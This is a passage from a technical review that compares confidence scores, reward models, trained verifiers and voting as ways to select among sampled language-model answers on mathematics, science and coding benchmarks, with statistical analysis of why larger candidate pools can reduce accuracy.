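Qwen was underconfident before training, although Huang and colleagues present the method as a fix for overconfidence. It answered 89% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so overconfidence could add at most 0.11 to its calibration error of 0.874. The rest must come from correct answers to which it gave a very low probability of "Yes", possibly because it tends to begin its verdict with some other word. If so, comparing the probability of "Yes" with that of "No" would remove much of the error without training.

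Training made little difference when confidence was used to weight votes. Huang and colleagues weighted the same 16 responses per question once by the original model's P(True) and once by the trained model's. Across three models and three data sets, the trained scores raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average and by at most 0.6. Qwen's calibration error on Object Counting fell from 0.724 to 0.058, but its accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 81.2%. This fits the earlier finding that calibration and within-question ranking are separate properties.

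### Best-of-16 with a reward model and with P(True)

Huang and colleagues drew 16 responses per question from each trained model, then selected one using either the model's own P(True) or a reward model of about the same size. For Llama, they used an outcome reward model from the RLHFlow project. For Qwen, they used the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Zhang and colleagues and took the lowest step score as the score for the whole response. The questions came from MathQA (mathematical word problems), Object Counting (counting the things listed in a short text) and ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions).

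| Generator | Test | Reward model | P(True) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 82.1% | 84.0% | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object Counting | 72.6% | 72.0% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 86.2% | 86.6% | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 87.5% | 86.8% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Object Counting | 76.6% | 76.4% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89.6% | 89.8% | +0.2 |

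Each scorer is more accurate in three comparisons, and P(True) leads by an average of 0.2 points. How much this lead means depends on the number of questions. The standard test sets have 2,985 questions for MathQA, 1,172 for ARC-Challenge and 250 for Object Counting. Both scorers choose from the same responses, so only questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If d is the fraction of the n questions where this happens, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

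With d at 10% and the full test sets, the standard error is 0.6 points on MathQA, 0.9 on ARC-Challenge and 2.0 on Object Counting. Llama's 1.9-point gain on MathQA is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The other five differences are at most 1.2 standard errors, but that doesn't prove the scorers are equal. For example, Llama's result on Object Counting is compatible with anything from a 4.5-point lead for the reward model to a 3.3-point lead for P(True).

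Even the MathQA gain is less certain than its standard error suggests. Another table in the same paper lists Best-of-N accuracy for Llama on MathQA with 16 responses as 81.0%, lower than both results above.

The choice of reward models also favours P(True). Both reward models specialise in mathematics, while ARC-Challenge tests science. P(True) was trained on each generator's own responses, including some to questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the same science collection. A closer comparison would use a reward model fine-tuned on those responses with right/wrong labels. In the SWIFT experiments, a reward model fine-tuned this way beat the best of six public ones on three of five data sets.

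The comparison cannot test whether unbounded reward scores are a problem, because Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and Qwen's reward model produces bounded scores.

Majority voting beat both scorers on two of the three tests. With 16 responses from the same trained models, voting scored 76.0% for Llama and 81.2% for Qwen on Object Counting, 3.4 and 4.6 points above the better scorer. It also led on ARC-Challenge by 0.5 and 1.4 points, but trailed both scorers on MathQA. The evidence that P(True) matches a reward model therefore comes partly from tests where majority voting was more accurate than either.

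### Self-certainty against two reward models

Self-certainty needs no training. Kang and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four benchmarks, three on mathematics and one on predicting the output of short Python programs. Averaged over small and large pools, Best-of-N with self-certainty reached 52.7%, compared with 47.9% for the first usable answer and 56.2% for a majority vote. Self-certainty therefore improved on the first usable answer by a little over half as much as voting did.

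Perplexity averaged 51.1%. On MATH problems of the second-highest difficulty, it favoured responses that contained no answer. Such responses often repeat text, which is easy to predict and so has high token probabilities. Kang and colleagues removed responses without an answer before selection, so they could not be chosen. Even so, perplexity's accuracy on MATH fell from 53.3% with eight candidates to 52.0% with 64, while self-certainty's rose from 54.6% to 56.7%.

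The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds results for two reward models on two of the benchmarks. One is a 3-billion-parameter outcome model, and the other is the 7-billion-parameter process model that Huang and colleagues used with Qwen. CRUXEval-O is the benchmark of Python programs.

| Rule | GSM8K, 8 candidates | GSM8K, 64 candidates | CRUXEval-O, 8 candidates | CRUXEval-O, 64 candidates |
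|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1% | 82.1% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Perplexity | 87.0% | 87.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Self-certainty | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| 3B outcome reward model | 88.6% | 89.9% | 42.0% | 39.6% |
| 7B process reward model | 93.5% | 95.2% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 91.0% | 47.6% | 50.4% |

On GSM8K, the process reward model beat self-certainty by about 6 points at both pool sizes. With 64 candidates, it chose a wrong answer for about 5% of questions, compared with 11% for self-certainty. All the differences Huang and colleagues found were much smaller. In this test, the reward model was judging the kind of problem it was built for, while self-certainty used no training.

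The outcome model was slightly better than self-certainty on GSM8K. On the Python programs, its choices were less accurate than the first usable answer, and more candidates made them worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that a poor scorer rates highly. The process model helped on the same programs even though it was trained on mathematics, so a reward model's speciality does not fully predict where it will work.

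Self-certainty also gained less than majority voting from extra candidates when the generator was a reasoning model, one that writes a long chain of thought before answering. Kang and colleagues ran a single trial with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on medium-difficulty MATH problems. Going from 4 to 64 candidates raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.6% with majority voting, but only from 83.3% to 84.1% with self-certainty.

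Kang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect self-certainty to reflect what a model has learned. They consider a small training step that makes a target token t more likely, and prove that it raises self-certainty at that position exactly when

p(t) > Σⱼ p(j)²

For a distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the right-hand side is 0.46. Training towards the first token therefore raises self-certainty, while training towards the second lowers it at first. The proof holds whether or not t belongs to a correct answer. It links self-certainty to the model's training text, so it gives a reason to trust the score only where that text was right.

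Self-certainty also partly reflects question difficulty, which does not help with selection because all candidates for one question share it. Average self-certainty fell as the MATH questions got harder, for both right and wrong responses. This could help a system decide which questions need more work.

### Entropy and reward on harder problems

Giannone and colleagues compared confidence and reward on more difficult tests, using 32 responses per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their confidence score is the median token entropy near the end of a response, and the response with the lowest value wins. In their code, the number of final tokens that count is

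tail length = √(average response length) / average token entropy

with both averages taken over the pool. For responses of 6,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3, the tail is about 258 tokens long.

The reward model was again the 7-billion-parameter process model from Zhang and colleagues. Giannone and colleagues used it as an outcome model, giving each response one score based on its last 2,048 tokens, so the score often ignored the start of the solution. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

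| Rule | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 45.3% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 42.3% | 18.9% |
| Lowest tail entropy | 52.5% | 52.5% | 34.2% | 46.3% | 22.0% |
| Highest reward | 51.7% | 59.2% | 36.7% | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| Majority vote | 60.8% | 65.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.0% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 60.8% | 68.3% | 36.7% | 47.9% | 18.5% |
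| Entropy filter, then vote weighted by reward | 61.7% | 68.3% | 39.2% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Coverage | 75.8% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 79.3% | 35.0% |

Used alone, the reward model beat entropy on three of these tests, nearly tied with it on AIME 2025 and lost badly on programming. On programming it did worse than choosing at random, much as the outcome model had on Python programs.

The last rule in the table before coverage keeps the 16 responses with the lowest entropy, then takes a vote weighted by reward. It was best or tied for best on four of the five mathematics competitions that Giannone and colleagues used. On AIME 2024, which the table omits, it reached 80.0%, compared with 72.5% for a plain vote.

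Most of the combined rule's advantage came from the reward model. With the same entropy filter, weighting votes by reward instead of equally raised average accuracy over the five competitions from 52.6% to 56.3%. Adding the filter to a reward-weighted vote contributed less. It raised accuracy by 0.9 points on AIME 2025 and 2.5 on HMMT 2025, made no difference on AIME 2026, and lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. For this model and these problems, using confidence instead of the reward model lowered accuracy, but confidence added a little information that the reward model lacked.

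Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy beat the plain vote on HMMT 2025 and on HMMT 2026, where it scored 34.1% against 28.8%, but lost by more than 8 points on AIME 2025. Giannone and colleagues attribute the difference to how rare the right answers are. On HMMT 2025, 16 of the 30 problems had at most two right responses out of 32, compared with 10 of 30 on AIME 2025. An answer that appears only twice in 32 responses will hardly ever win a vote, but it can still have the lowest entropy.

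This pattern did not hold for a second generator, gemma-4-E2B-it, which was right less often than Qwen on both HMMT tests. Entropy and voting tied at 20.0% on HMMT 2025, but on HMMT 2026 voting scored 33.3% and entropy 21.2%. Voting is unreliable when right answers are rare, but the model is not necessarily more certain of the right answer than of the wrong ones.

These tests are also small. On a 30-problem competition, each problem is worth 3.3 points. If only one of the two selection rules is right on 20% of the problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 8 points. The paper's much smaller error margins measure how results vary when the model answers the same problems again, not how they would vary with a different set of problems.

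In a comparison with other confidence methods, Giannone and colleagues report the version of each confidence score that did best on each test. Their entropy score reaches 64.2% on AIME 2026 in that comparison, but 54.2% when they use one version for every data set. A developer who has no marked answers cannot pick the best version in advance, so the lower number is the fairer guide.

Giannone and colleagues found that increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates hardly improved selection accuracy. Averaged over all seven tests, weighted by size, coverage rose from 58.1% to 73.2%, but the accuracy of entropy selection rose only from 40.6% to 40.8%, and that of voting fell from 39.4% to 39.0%.

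### A verifier trained for one generator

Public reward models have to score answers from generators they were not trained on. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, instead tested a verifier trained on one generator's own right and wrong responses. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), trained with reinforcement learning on each task until it stopped improving.

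The verifier is a fine-tuned copy of the generator. It takes the question and the proposed answer and scores the written reasoning by its average log-probability per token, rather than outputting a reward. This score should be higher for sound reasoning towards a right answer than for reasoning towards a wrong one.

Training on correct responses alone did not produce this behaviour. The verifier mostly ignored the answer, probably because the answer is so much shorter than the reasoning. Korman therefore added a second term to the loss:

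max(0, 1 − (ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻))

Here ℓ⁺ is the average score of the right responses to a question, and ℓ⁻ is the average score of the wrong ones. Averages of −0.4 and −0.9 differ by 0.5, so the penalty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 1. This term directly trains the model to distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question.

Korman drew 32 responses per question and counted only questions with at least one right and one wrong response. The Countdown task is to combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

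| Rule | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Generator's own log-probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random response | 56.1% | 63.8% |

In Korman's tests on GSM8K, choosing answers by the generator's own log-probability was no better than choosing at random. On Countdown it helped, but less than picking the response with the shortest reasoning. Wrong attempts at Countdown often run long because the model keeps trying new combinations. Korman did not test P(True) or self-certainty, so the results are evidence only against log-probability, a weak measure of confidence.

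Leaving out questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong makes the differences look larger than they would be in use. In GSM8K's test set, 472 of the 1,319 questions had both correct and wrong answers, so the verifier's 13.4-point lead over log-probability on those questions becomes about 4.8 points over the whole set. On Countdown, 3,483 of the 5,000 test questions were mixed, and the lead shrinks from 21.2 points to about 15.

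Countdown answers are also unusually easy to verify. A few lines of code can check whether an expression uses the right numbers and equals the target, so no trained verifier is needed. Korman points out that a Countdown answer is a full expression that reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. The GSM8K results are therefore a better guide to other tasks, and in those results the verifier's lead over a majority vote was within the margin of error.

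The verifier and voting did well on different GSM8K questions. When correct responses were in the minority, the verifier chose one 38.3% of the time and voting did so 19.3% of the time. When correct responses were in the majority, voting was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. The verifier can therefore be more accurate than voting on hard questions and less accurate on easy ones, so the overall result depends on the mix of questions.

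### Tasks where answers cannot be matched

Confidence would be most useful for essays, designs and programs, where a system cannot count matching answers. Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on LiveCodeBench programming problems with two generators.

| Generator | Single sample | Model picks the most consistent of 8 | Self-certainty, 8 candidates | Self-certainty, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
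| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.1% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 52.1% | 54.5% | 54.7% | 55.4% |

Self-certainty added 3 to 4 points for both generators, even though one was four times as large as the other. Asking the model which response agreed best with the others worked almost as well for the larger generator but much less well for the smaller one.

Giannone and colleagues tested tail entropy on engineering designs, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate code for an object's three-dimensional shape from a picture. They scored each design by the volume it shared with the true shape, divided by the total volume the two covered. Choosing the lowest-entropy design out of 128 raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.45, about a tenth of the gain possible from always choosing the best design, which would average 0.83.

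Choosing replies by entropy did not help with medical advice. On 100 hard questions from HealthBench, a test of health conversations, a larger model graded each reply against a list of points that experts wanted it to cover. The lowest-entropy replies scored 1.5% below the average reply. Giannone and colleagues suggest that a model can be confident in a reply that leaves out important points. Token probabilities may be much more useful for judging whether a calculation is going well than whether advice is complete.

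These three experiments show that choosing answers by the model's own confidence can beat choosing at random on some open-ended tasks. None of them included a reward model, so they don't measure how much better one would have done.

### Which conditions favour each scorer

The table gives the accuracy of selection by confidence minus that of selection by the reward model or verifier, in percentage points, when each is used to pick a single response. For Kang and colleagues, it uses the results from pools of 64 candidates.

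| Study | Generator | Confidence | Reward model or verifier | Difference by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama, 8B | trained P(True) | 8B outcome model | MathQA +1.9, Object Counting −0.6, ARC-Challenge +0.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen, 7B | trained P(True) | 7B process model | MathQA −0.7, Object Counting −0.2, ARC-Challenge +0.2 |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama, 8B | self-certainty | 7B process model | GSM8K −6.3, CRUXEval-O −2.8 |
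| Kang and colleagues | Llama, 8B | self-certainty | 3B outcome model | GSM8K −1.0, CRUXEval-O +6.2 |
| Giannone and colleagues | Qwen, 4B | tail entropy | 7B process model | AIME 2025 +0.8, AIME 2026 −6.7, HMMT 2025 −2.5, GPQA-Diamond −0.9, LiveCodeBench +7.2 |
| Korman (mixed questions only) | Qwen, 0.6B | log-probability | 0.6B verifier | Countdown −21.2, GSM8K −13.4 |

How well the reward model fits the task matters most. Reward models and verifiers beat confidence by the widest margins when they were trained on mathematics problems and then judged mathematics problems. Confidence had its largest leads on code, where two reward models did worse than picking at random or taking the first usable answer. A reward model built for the task should therefore beat confidence, but confidence may work better for a developer who would have to borrow a reward model from another field.

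The type of confidence score probably matters too. Trained P(True) was within 2 points of the reward model in all six comparisons, while untrained scores were often much worse. But the studies used different generators and questions, so training may not be the reason. Huang and colleagues found that training barely changed the results of weighted votes, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that even untrained P(True) ranked candidates better than average token probability.

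When a system can match final answers, a plain vote is often more accurate than ranking by either a reward model or the model's own confidence. Voting beat both on Object Counting, ARC-Challenge, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and, with 64 candidates, CRUXEval-O. A reward model is then worth running mainly to weight the votes or to pick out correct answers when most responses are wrong.

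## Diagnostic tests of how each scorer fails

A scorer can pick right answers for a poor reason, such as a preference for familiar wording, and fail on questions where that preference doesn't favor the right answer. Researchers look for such weaknesses by altering the candidates before scoring them, and by examining results separately for hard questions and large candidate pools.

### Confidence in disrupted reasoning

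Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence depends on the logical links between the steps of a solution. They drew 10 candidates per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The questions came from MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two multiple-choice logic datasets, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. They then disrupted the reasoning in each candidate and recomputed three confidence scores: self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy. If these scores depended on the logic, selecting answers by them should yield far fewer right ones after the disruption.

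One disruption, masking, hides the earlier steps from the model while it scores a step. Average log-probability normally uses

log p(token | question, earlier steps, start of this step)

and the masked version uses

log p(token | question, start of this step)

A harsher version of the test hides the question as well. Kim and Kim also shuffled the sentences, and in another test they computed the scores with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is too small to follow much of the reasoning. The table gives selection accuracy averaged over the three scores.

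| Model and questions | Undisturbed | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | Small scorer | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all five sets | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama, all five sets | 32.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Phi, all five sets | 32.4% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0% | 45.5% | 42.9% | 32.8% | 44.4% |

Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than 1% and conclude that confidence tracks fluency more than logic. Their table shows larger losses, averaging 1.5 points over the three models when the earlier steps were hidden and 3.5 points with the small scorer. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen lost 19 points with the small scorer.

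These numbers are doubtful. The same table gives Qwen an accuracy of 36% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, while the paper's appendix gives about 96%. In the appendix, using the small scorer lowers selection accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by only 0 to 2.5 points, depending on the confidence score. Averaged over all the models, benchmarks and confidence scores there, the small scorer lowers it by 1.6 points and shuffling by 1.2. Most of the selection accuracy remains in both the table and the appendix, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

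Accuracy that holds up is also weak evidence about what confidence measures. On MATH-500, almost all of Qwen's candidates are right, so nearly any rule would pick a right one. A loss of 1.6 points would be trivial if confidence had gained 10 points over a random choice, but most of the benefit if it had gained only two. A more sensitive test would check whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones for the same question.

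Fluency is one possible explanation for the result, but a score that still works after masking may instead measure whether each step is correct in itself. A model that scores one step at a time can detect an error inside that step, such as "17 × 6 = 112", but not a conflict between steps, such as using x = 4 after deriving x = 5. Kim and Kim also had GPT-4o-mini reword Qwen's steps on MATH-500, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or one question in 500. But rewording leaves the mathematics intact, so a score that measured only logic should not change either.

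To isolate the links between steps, Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score:

contrastive score = R − 0.5 · R̂

R is the ordinary confidence score, and R̂ is the score with the question and earlier steps hidden. A candidate with R = 12 and R̂ = 10 gets 7, while one with R = 11 and R̂ = 6 gets 8. The second ranks higher because its steps depend more on the question and earlier steps.

The paper's text reports that the contrastive score raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.1%, but its table shows self-certainty ahead on all five benchmarks, averaging 58.6% against 57.9%. The contrastive score also fell less than self-certainty in the table when the sentences were out of order, although it was designed to respond more strongly to such changes. The paper therefore doesn't establish that the contrastive score improves selection.

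### High confidence on hard tasks

On tasks that require planning and tool use, picking the candidate a model is most confident in can be less accurate than picking one at random. Zhao and colleagues drew 64 candidates per task on tau2-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks. For four of the five models in their main comparison, the candidate with the highest self-certainty succeeded less often than a random one.

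| Model | Random candidate | Highest self-certainty | Lowest entropy centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 9.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.9% | 18.0% | 35.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 12.2% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 26.5% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.9% | 57.0% | 65.0% |

The results for selected candidates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 tasks. The smallest gaps would then be only two or three tasks. The failure was much bigger in a separate test on a larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, where choosing the candidate with the most confident ending cut the success rate from 66% to 32%.

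The last column of the table uses Zhao and colleagues' own score, which favours early uncertainty. To compute it, they first divide the response into phases. A high-entropy phase starts at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% and ends when two tokens in a row fall in the bottom 80%. If phase n has length mₙ and midpoint pₙ, and the response has L tokens, the entropy centroid is

C = Σₙ mₙpₙ / (L · Σₙ mₙ)

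Suppose a 1,000-token response has a 40-token phase centred on token 200 and a 10-token phase centred on token 700. Its centroid is (8,000 + 7,000) / 50,000 = 0.30. If the long phase came second, the centroid would be 0.60. Zhao and colleagues discard candidates whose centroid is far from the pool's average, which removes many broken or repetitive responses. They then pick the remaining candidate with the lowest centroid.

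This choice beat a random candidate in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison, by 5.3 points on average. When Zhao and colleagues weighted each token by its actual entropy instead of counting every token in a phase equally, accuracy was 5.8 points lower on average.

Confidence has a similar weakness on programming problems. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, measured confidence as the negative average log-probability of the five most likely tokens at each position, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability. Across LiveCodeBench as a whole, GPT-OSS-120B's correct programs had higher confidence than its wrong ones. But on problems where fewer than 20% of its programs were correct, the wrong programs averaged 9.03 and the correct ones 8.79. Some of the wrong programs had extremely high confidence,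 so a rule that picks the program with the highest confidence will tend to pick those.

These averages mix programs for different problems, but the failure also appears when candidates for the same problem are ranked against each other. With 64 candidates, selecting by self-certainty did worse than selecting at random in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On the HMMT competition, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.5% to 68.0%.

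Kong and colleagues suggest that a hard problem usually has several plausible approaches, so a model that is certain from the start may have settled on a wrong one too soon. Their score rewards confidence that begins low and ends high:

consilience score = final confidence − 3 · early confidence

Each term averages confidence over a fifth of the reasoning, excluding the first 5%. A candidate with early confidence of 10 and final confidence of 12.5 scores −17.5. A candidate with 9 and 11 scores −16 and ranks higher, although its confidence is lower both early and at the end.

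On LiveCodeBench, this rule raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 65.7% for a random choice to 69.7%. Compared with choosing by average confidence, it gained 13.7 points on the middle third of problems by difficulty and 3.8 on the hardest third, but lost 0.9 on the easiest third. Kong and colleagues chose the weight of 3 using one model on LiveCodeBench and kept it for the other tests. A much larger weight lowers accuracy, because low early confidence can also be a sign of muddled reasoning.

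In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that confidence rose more between the first and last tenth of correct responses than of incorrect ones. They used 512 responses per AIME 2025 problem from each of four models. They tentatively suggest that reinforcement learning on correct answers strengthens the ending of correct solutions more than any single beginning, because these solutions begin in many different ways but end in the same answer.

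Early confidence may still be a sign of a correct answer on easy questions. Kim and Kim found that selecting among Qwen's MATH-500 solutions by self-certainty worked about as well using only the first part of each solution as using the whole text. Qwen answers nearly all of those questions correctly, so its early confidence is usually justified.

### Why a larger pool can make selection worse

Best-of-N returns a right answer when the highest-scoring right candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Drawing more samples raises both top scores. If wrong candidates have a lower average score but a wider spread, their top score rises faster and eventually overtakes that of the right candidates.

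Suppose right candidates have normally distributed scores with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, while wrong candidates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. To a first approximation, the largest of n normal draws is

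mean + standard deviation · √(2 log n)

With n candidates of each kind, the two top scores are equal when

1.5 + √(2 log n) = 1.5 · √(2 log n)

This gives √(2 log n) = 3, so log n = 4.5 and n is about 90. The general formula, with μ for means, s for standard deviations, and the subscripts r and w for right and wrong, is

n\* = exp[(μᵣ − μ_w)² / (2(s_w − sᵣ)²)]

The approximation puts the crossing too early because it places the largest of 90 draws 3 standard deviations above the mean, when the average is about 2.5. The average top scores meet at about 450 candidates of each kind. Direct calculation gives the chance that a right candidate has the highest score.

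| Candidates of each kind | Chance that a right one wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 90 | 65% |
| 450 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 21% |

A developer who tested only small pools would not see this decline. If a single draw is right 50% of the time, Best-of-2 is right 65% of the time, Best-of-20 about 76%, and Best-of-180 about 65% again. Accuracy rises at first because a very small pool may contain no right candidate.

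When scores are normally distributed, the means determine whether accuracy first rises or falls as N grows, and the spreads determine its direction at large N. Accuracy rises and then falls if right candidates have the higher mean but the narrower spread, and falls and then recovers if they have the lower mean but the wider spread. Yano and colleagues show that even when right candidates have both the higher mean and the wider spread, the error rate shrinks only as a power of N. With a perfect scorer, whose accuracy equals coverage, it shrinks exponentially.

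Rescaling the scores cannot prevent the decline, because the same wrong candidate stays on top. The argument also applies to confidence, since it depends only on how the scores of right and wrong candidates are distributed. When Kong and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B's programs by average confidence, the results improved at first as the pool grew, then became much worse.

### How often reward models pick worse answers from larger pools

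Yano and colleagues looked for this decline in real reward models. They used the 10,000 responses that Brown and colleagues had collected for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answering model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the responses with six highly ranked reward models and simulated Best-of-N for many pool sizes.

Correct responses had a higher average score than wrong ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher average and wrong responses had the wider spread, a combination that eventually lowers accuracy as candidates are added if scores are normally distributed. Yet average accuracy over all problems kept rising up to 8,192 candidates for the four reward models in the table. The "affected" columns cover only problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, where accuracy drops as the reward model picks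 high-scoring wrong answers.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | All, with stopping rule | Affected, N = 32 | Affected, N = 8,192 | Affected, with stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
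| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The affected problems are defined by their falling accuracy, so they show how severe the decline can be but not how common it is. The decline is rarer than the 71% figure suggests for at least two reasons. First, the crossing can lie far beyond any practical pool size. With means 3 apart and standard deviations 0.5 apart, the formula puts it at about 66 million candidates. Second, scores are often far from normally distributed. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. Very low scores widen the spread without making a wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

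The stopping rule in the table tries to detect the crossing without any marked answers. It works as follows:

1. Draw and score at least 32 candidates.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers.
3. If the other distribution has the wider spread, calculate n\* from the formula.
4. Stop if the number of candidates has reached n\*, and return the highest-scoring one so far. Otherwise draw another and repeat, up to the planned limit.

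With a limit of 8,192, the rule used 21% to 32% fewer samples and barely changed overall accuracy. On the affected problems, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and stopping at 32 samples would have been better. One likely reason is that accuracy starts to fall well before the two top scores meet, so a rule that stops when they meet stops too late.

The rule treats the higher-scoring group as right, so it can also classify wrong answers as right. This does the most harm when wrong answers have a higher mean score but right answers have a wider spread, because the rule may stop before accuracy recovers. Yano and colleagues found that combination in 1.4% of cases.

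### Voting among the winners of small pools

A system can avoid relying on one extreme score without discarding any samples. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that Best-of-N depends partly on luck. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, Best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time across repeated pools of samples. A vote among many such selections will find the right answer if that answer is selected most often.

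Drawing many separate pools would take a lot of compute, so the method reuses one pool of N candidates. It draws thousands of random subsets of size m from that pool, with replacement, and picks the highest-scoring candidate in each. It then returns the final answer picked most often. It scores each candidate only once, so the extra computation is negligible.

The result can be calculated without drawing any subsets. The candidate ranked r wins a subset when the subset contains it and nothing ranked higher, which has probability

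((N − r + 1)/N)^m − ((N − r)/N)^m

With N = 10 and m = 3, the four top-ranked candidates win 27.1%, 21.7%, 16.9% and 12.7% of the subsets. Suppose the top candidate has a wrong answer that no other candidate shares, while the second and fourth share the right answer. The right answer then wins by 34.4% to 27.1%, whereas Best-of-10 would return the wrong one.

For large N, this probability is nearly proportional to (N − r + 1)^(m − 1), so the method nearly matches the Borda vote described earlier with p = m − 1. Rakhsha and colleagues often use m = √N, which gives m = 11 and p = 10 for 128 candidates. The reward model's ranking therefore had far more influence on the vote than the self-certainty ranking did in tests by Kang and colleagues, where the best p was about 1.

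Rakhsha and colleagues tested their method on all 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three answering models and two reward models, and it beat Best-of-N in 25 of them. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with 128 candidates.

| Answering model | Reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Vote weighted by reward | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
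| Llama-3.1-8B | GRM | 56.7% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM | 60.6% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

Most of the gain over Best-of-N comes from counting votes, since the reward-weighted vote is at most 2.5 points behind. But weighting by raw reward is less dependable. On CommonsenseQA, with Qwen and GRM, it reached 54.9%, while a plain vote reached 76.2% and Majority of the Bests reached 77.4%. Negative scores are a likely cause, and using ranks avoids them.

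The method still fails when a wrong answer is both common and highly scored, because that answer wins most of the subsets. Like any vote, it also needs final answers that software can match.

### Which mistakes a second scorer can catch

A reward model's mistakes depend on its training data. It may give inaccurate scores to text unlike its training examples, as the outcome reward model did with Python programs in the head-to-head tests. It may also overweight a feature that was correlated with good answers in training. If people tended to prefer neatly formatted solutions, a wrong solution that is neatly formatted can get a very high score.

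Confidence has a different weakness: the model that made the mistake also judges it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 computer science students collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate overall. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but repeated sampling cannot expose an error shared by every sample, in any model.

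A second model might share the misconception. In a smaller exploratory test, Ding found that two Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may have learned some of the same errors as the generator.

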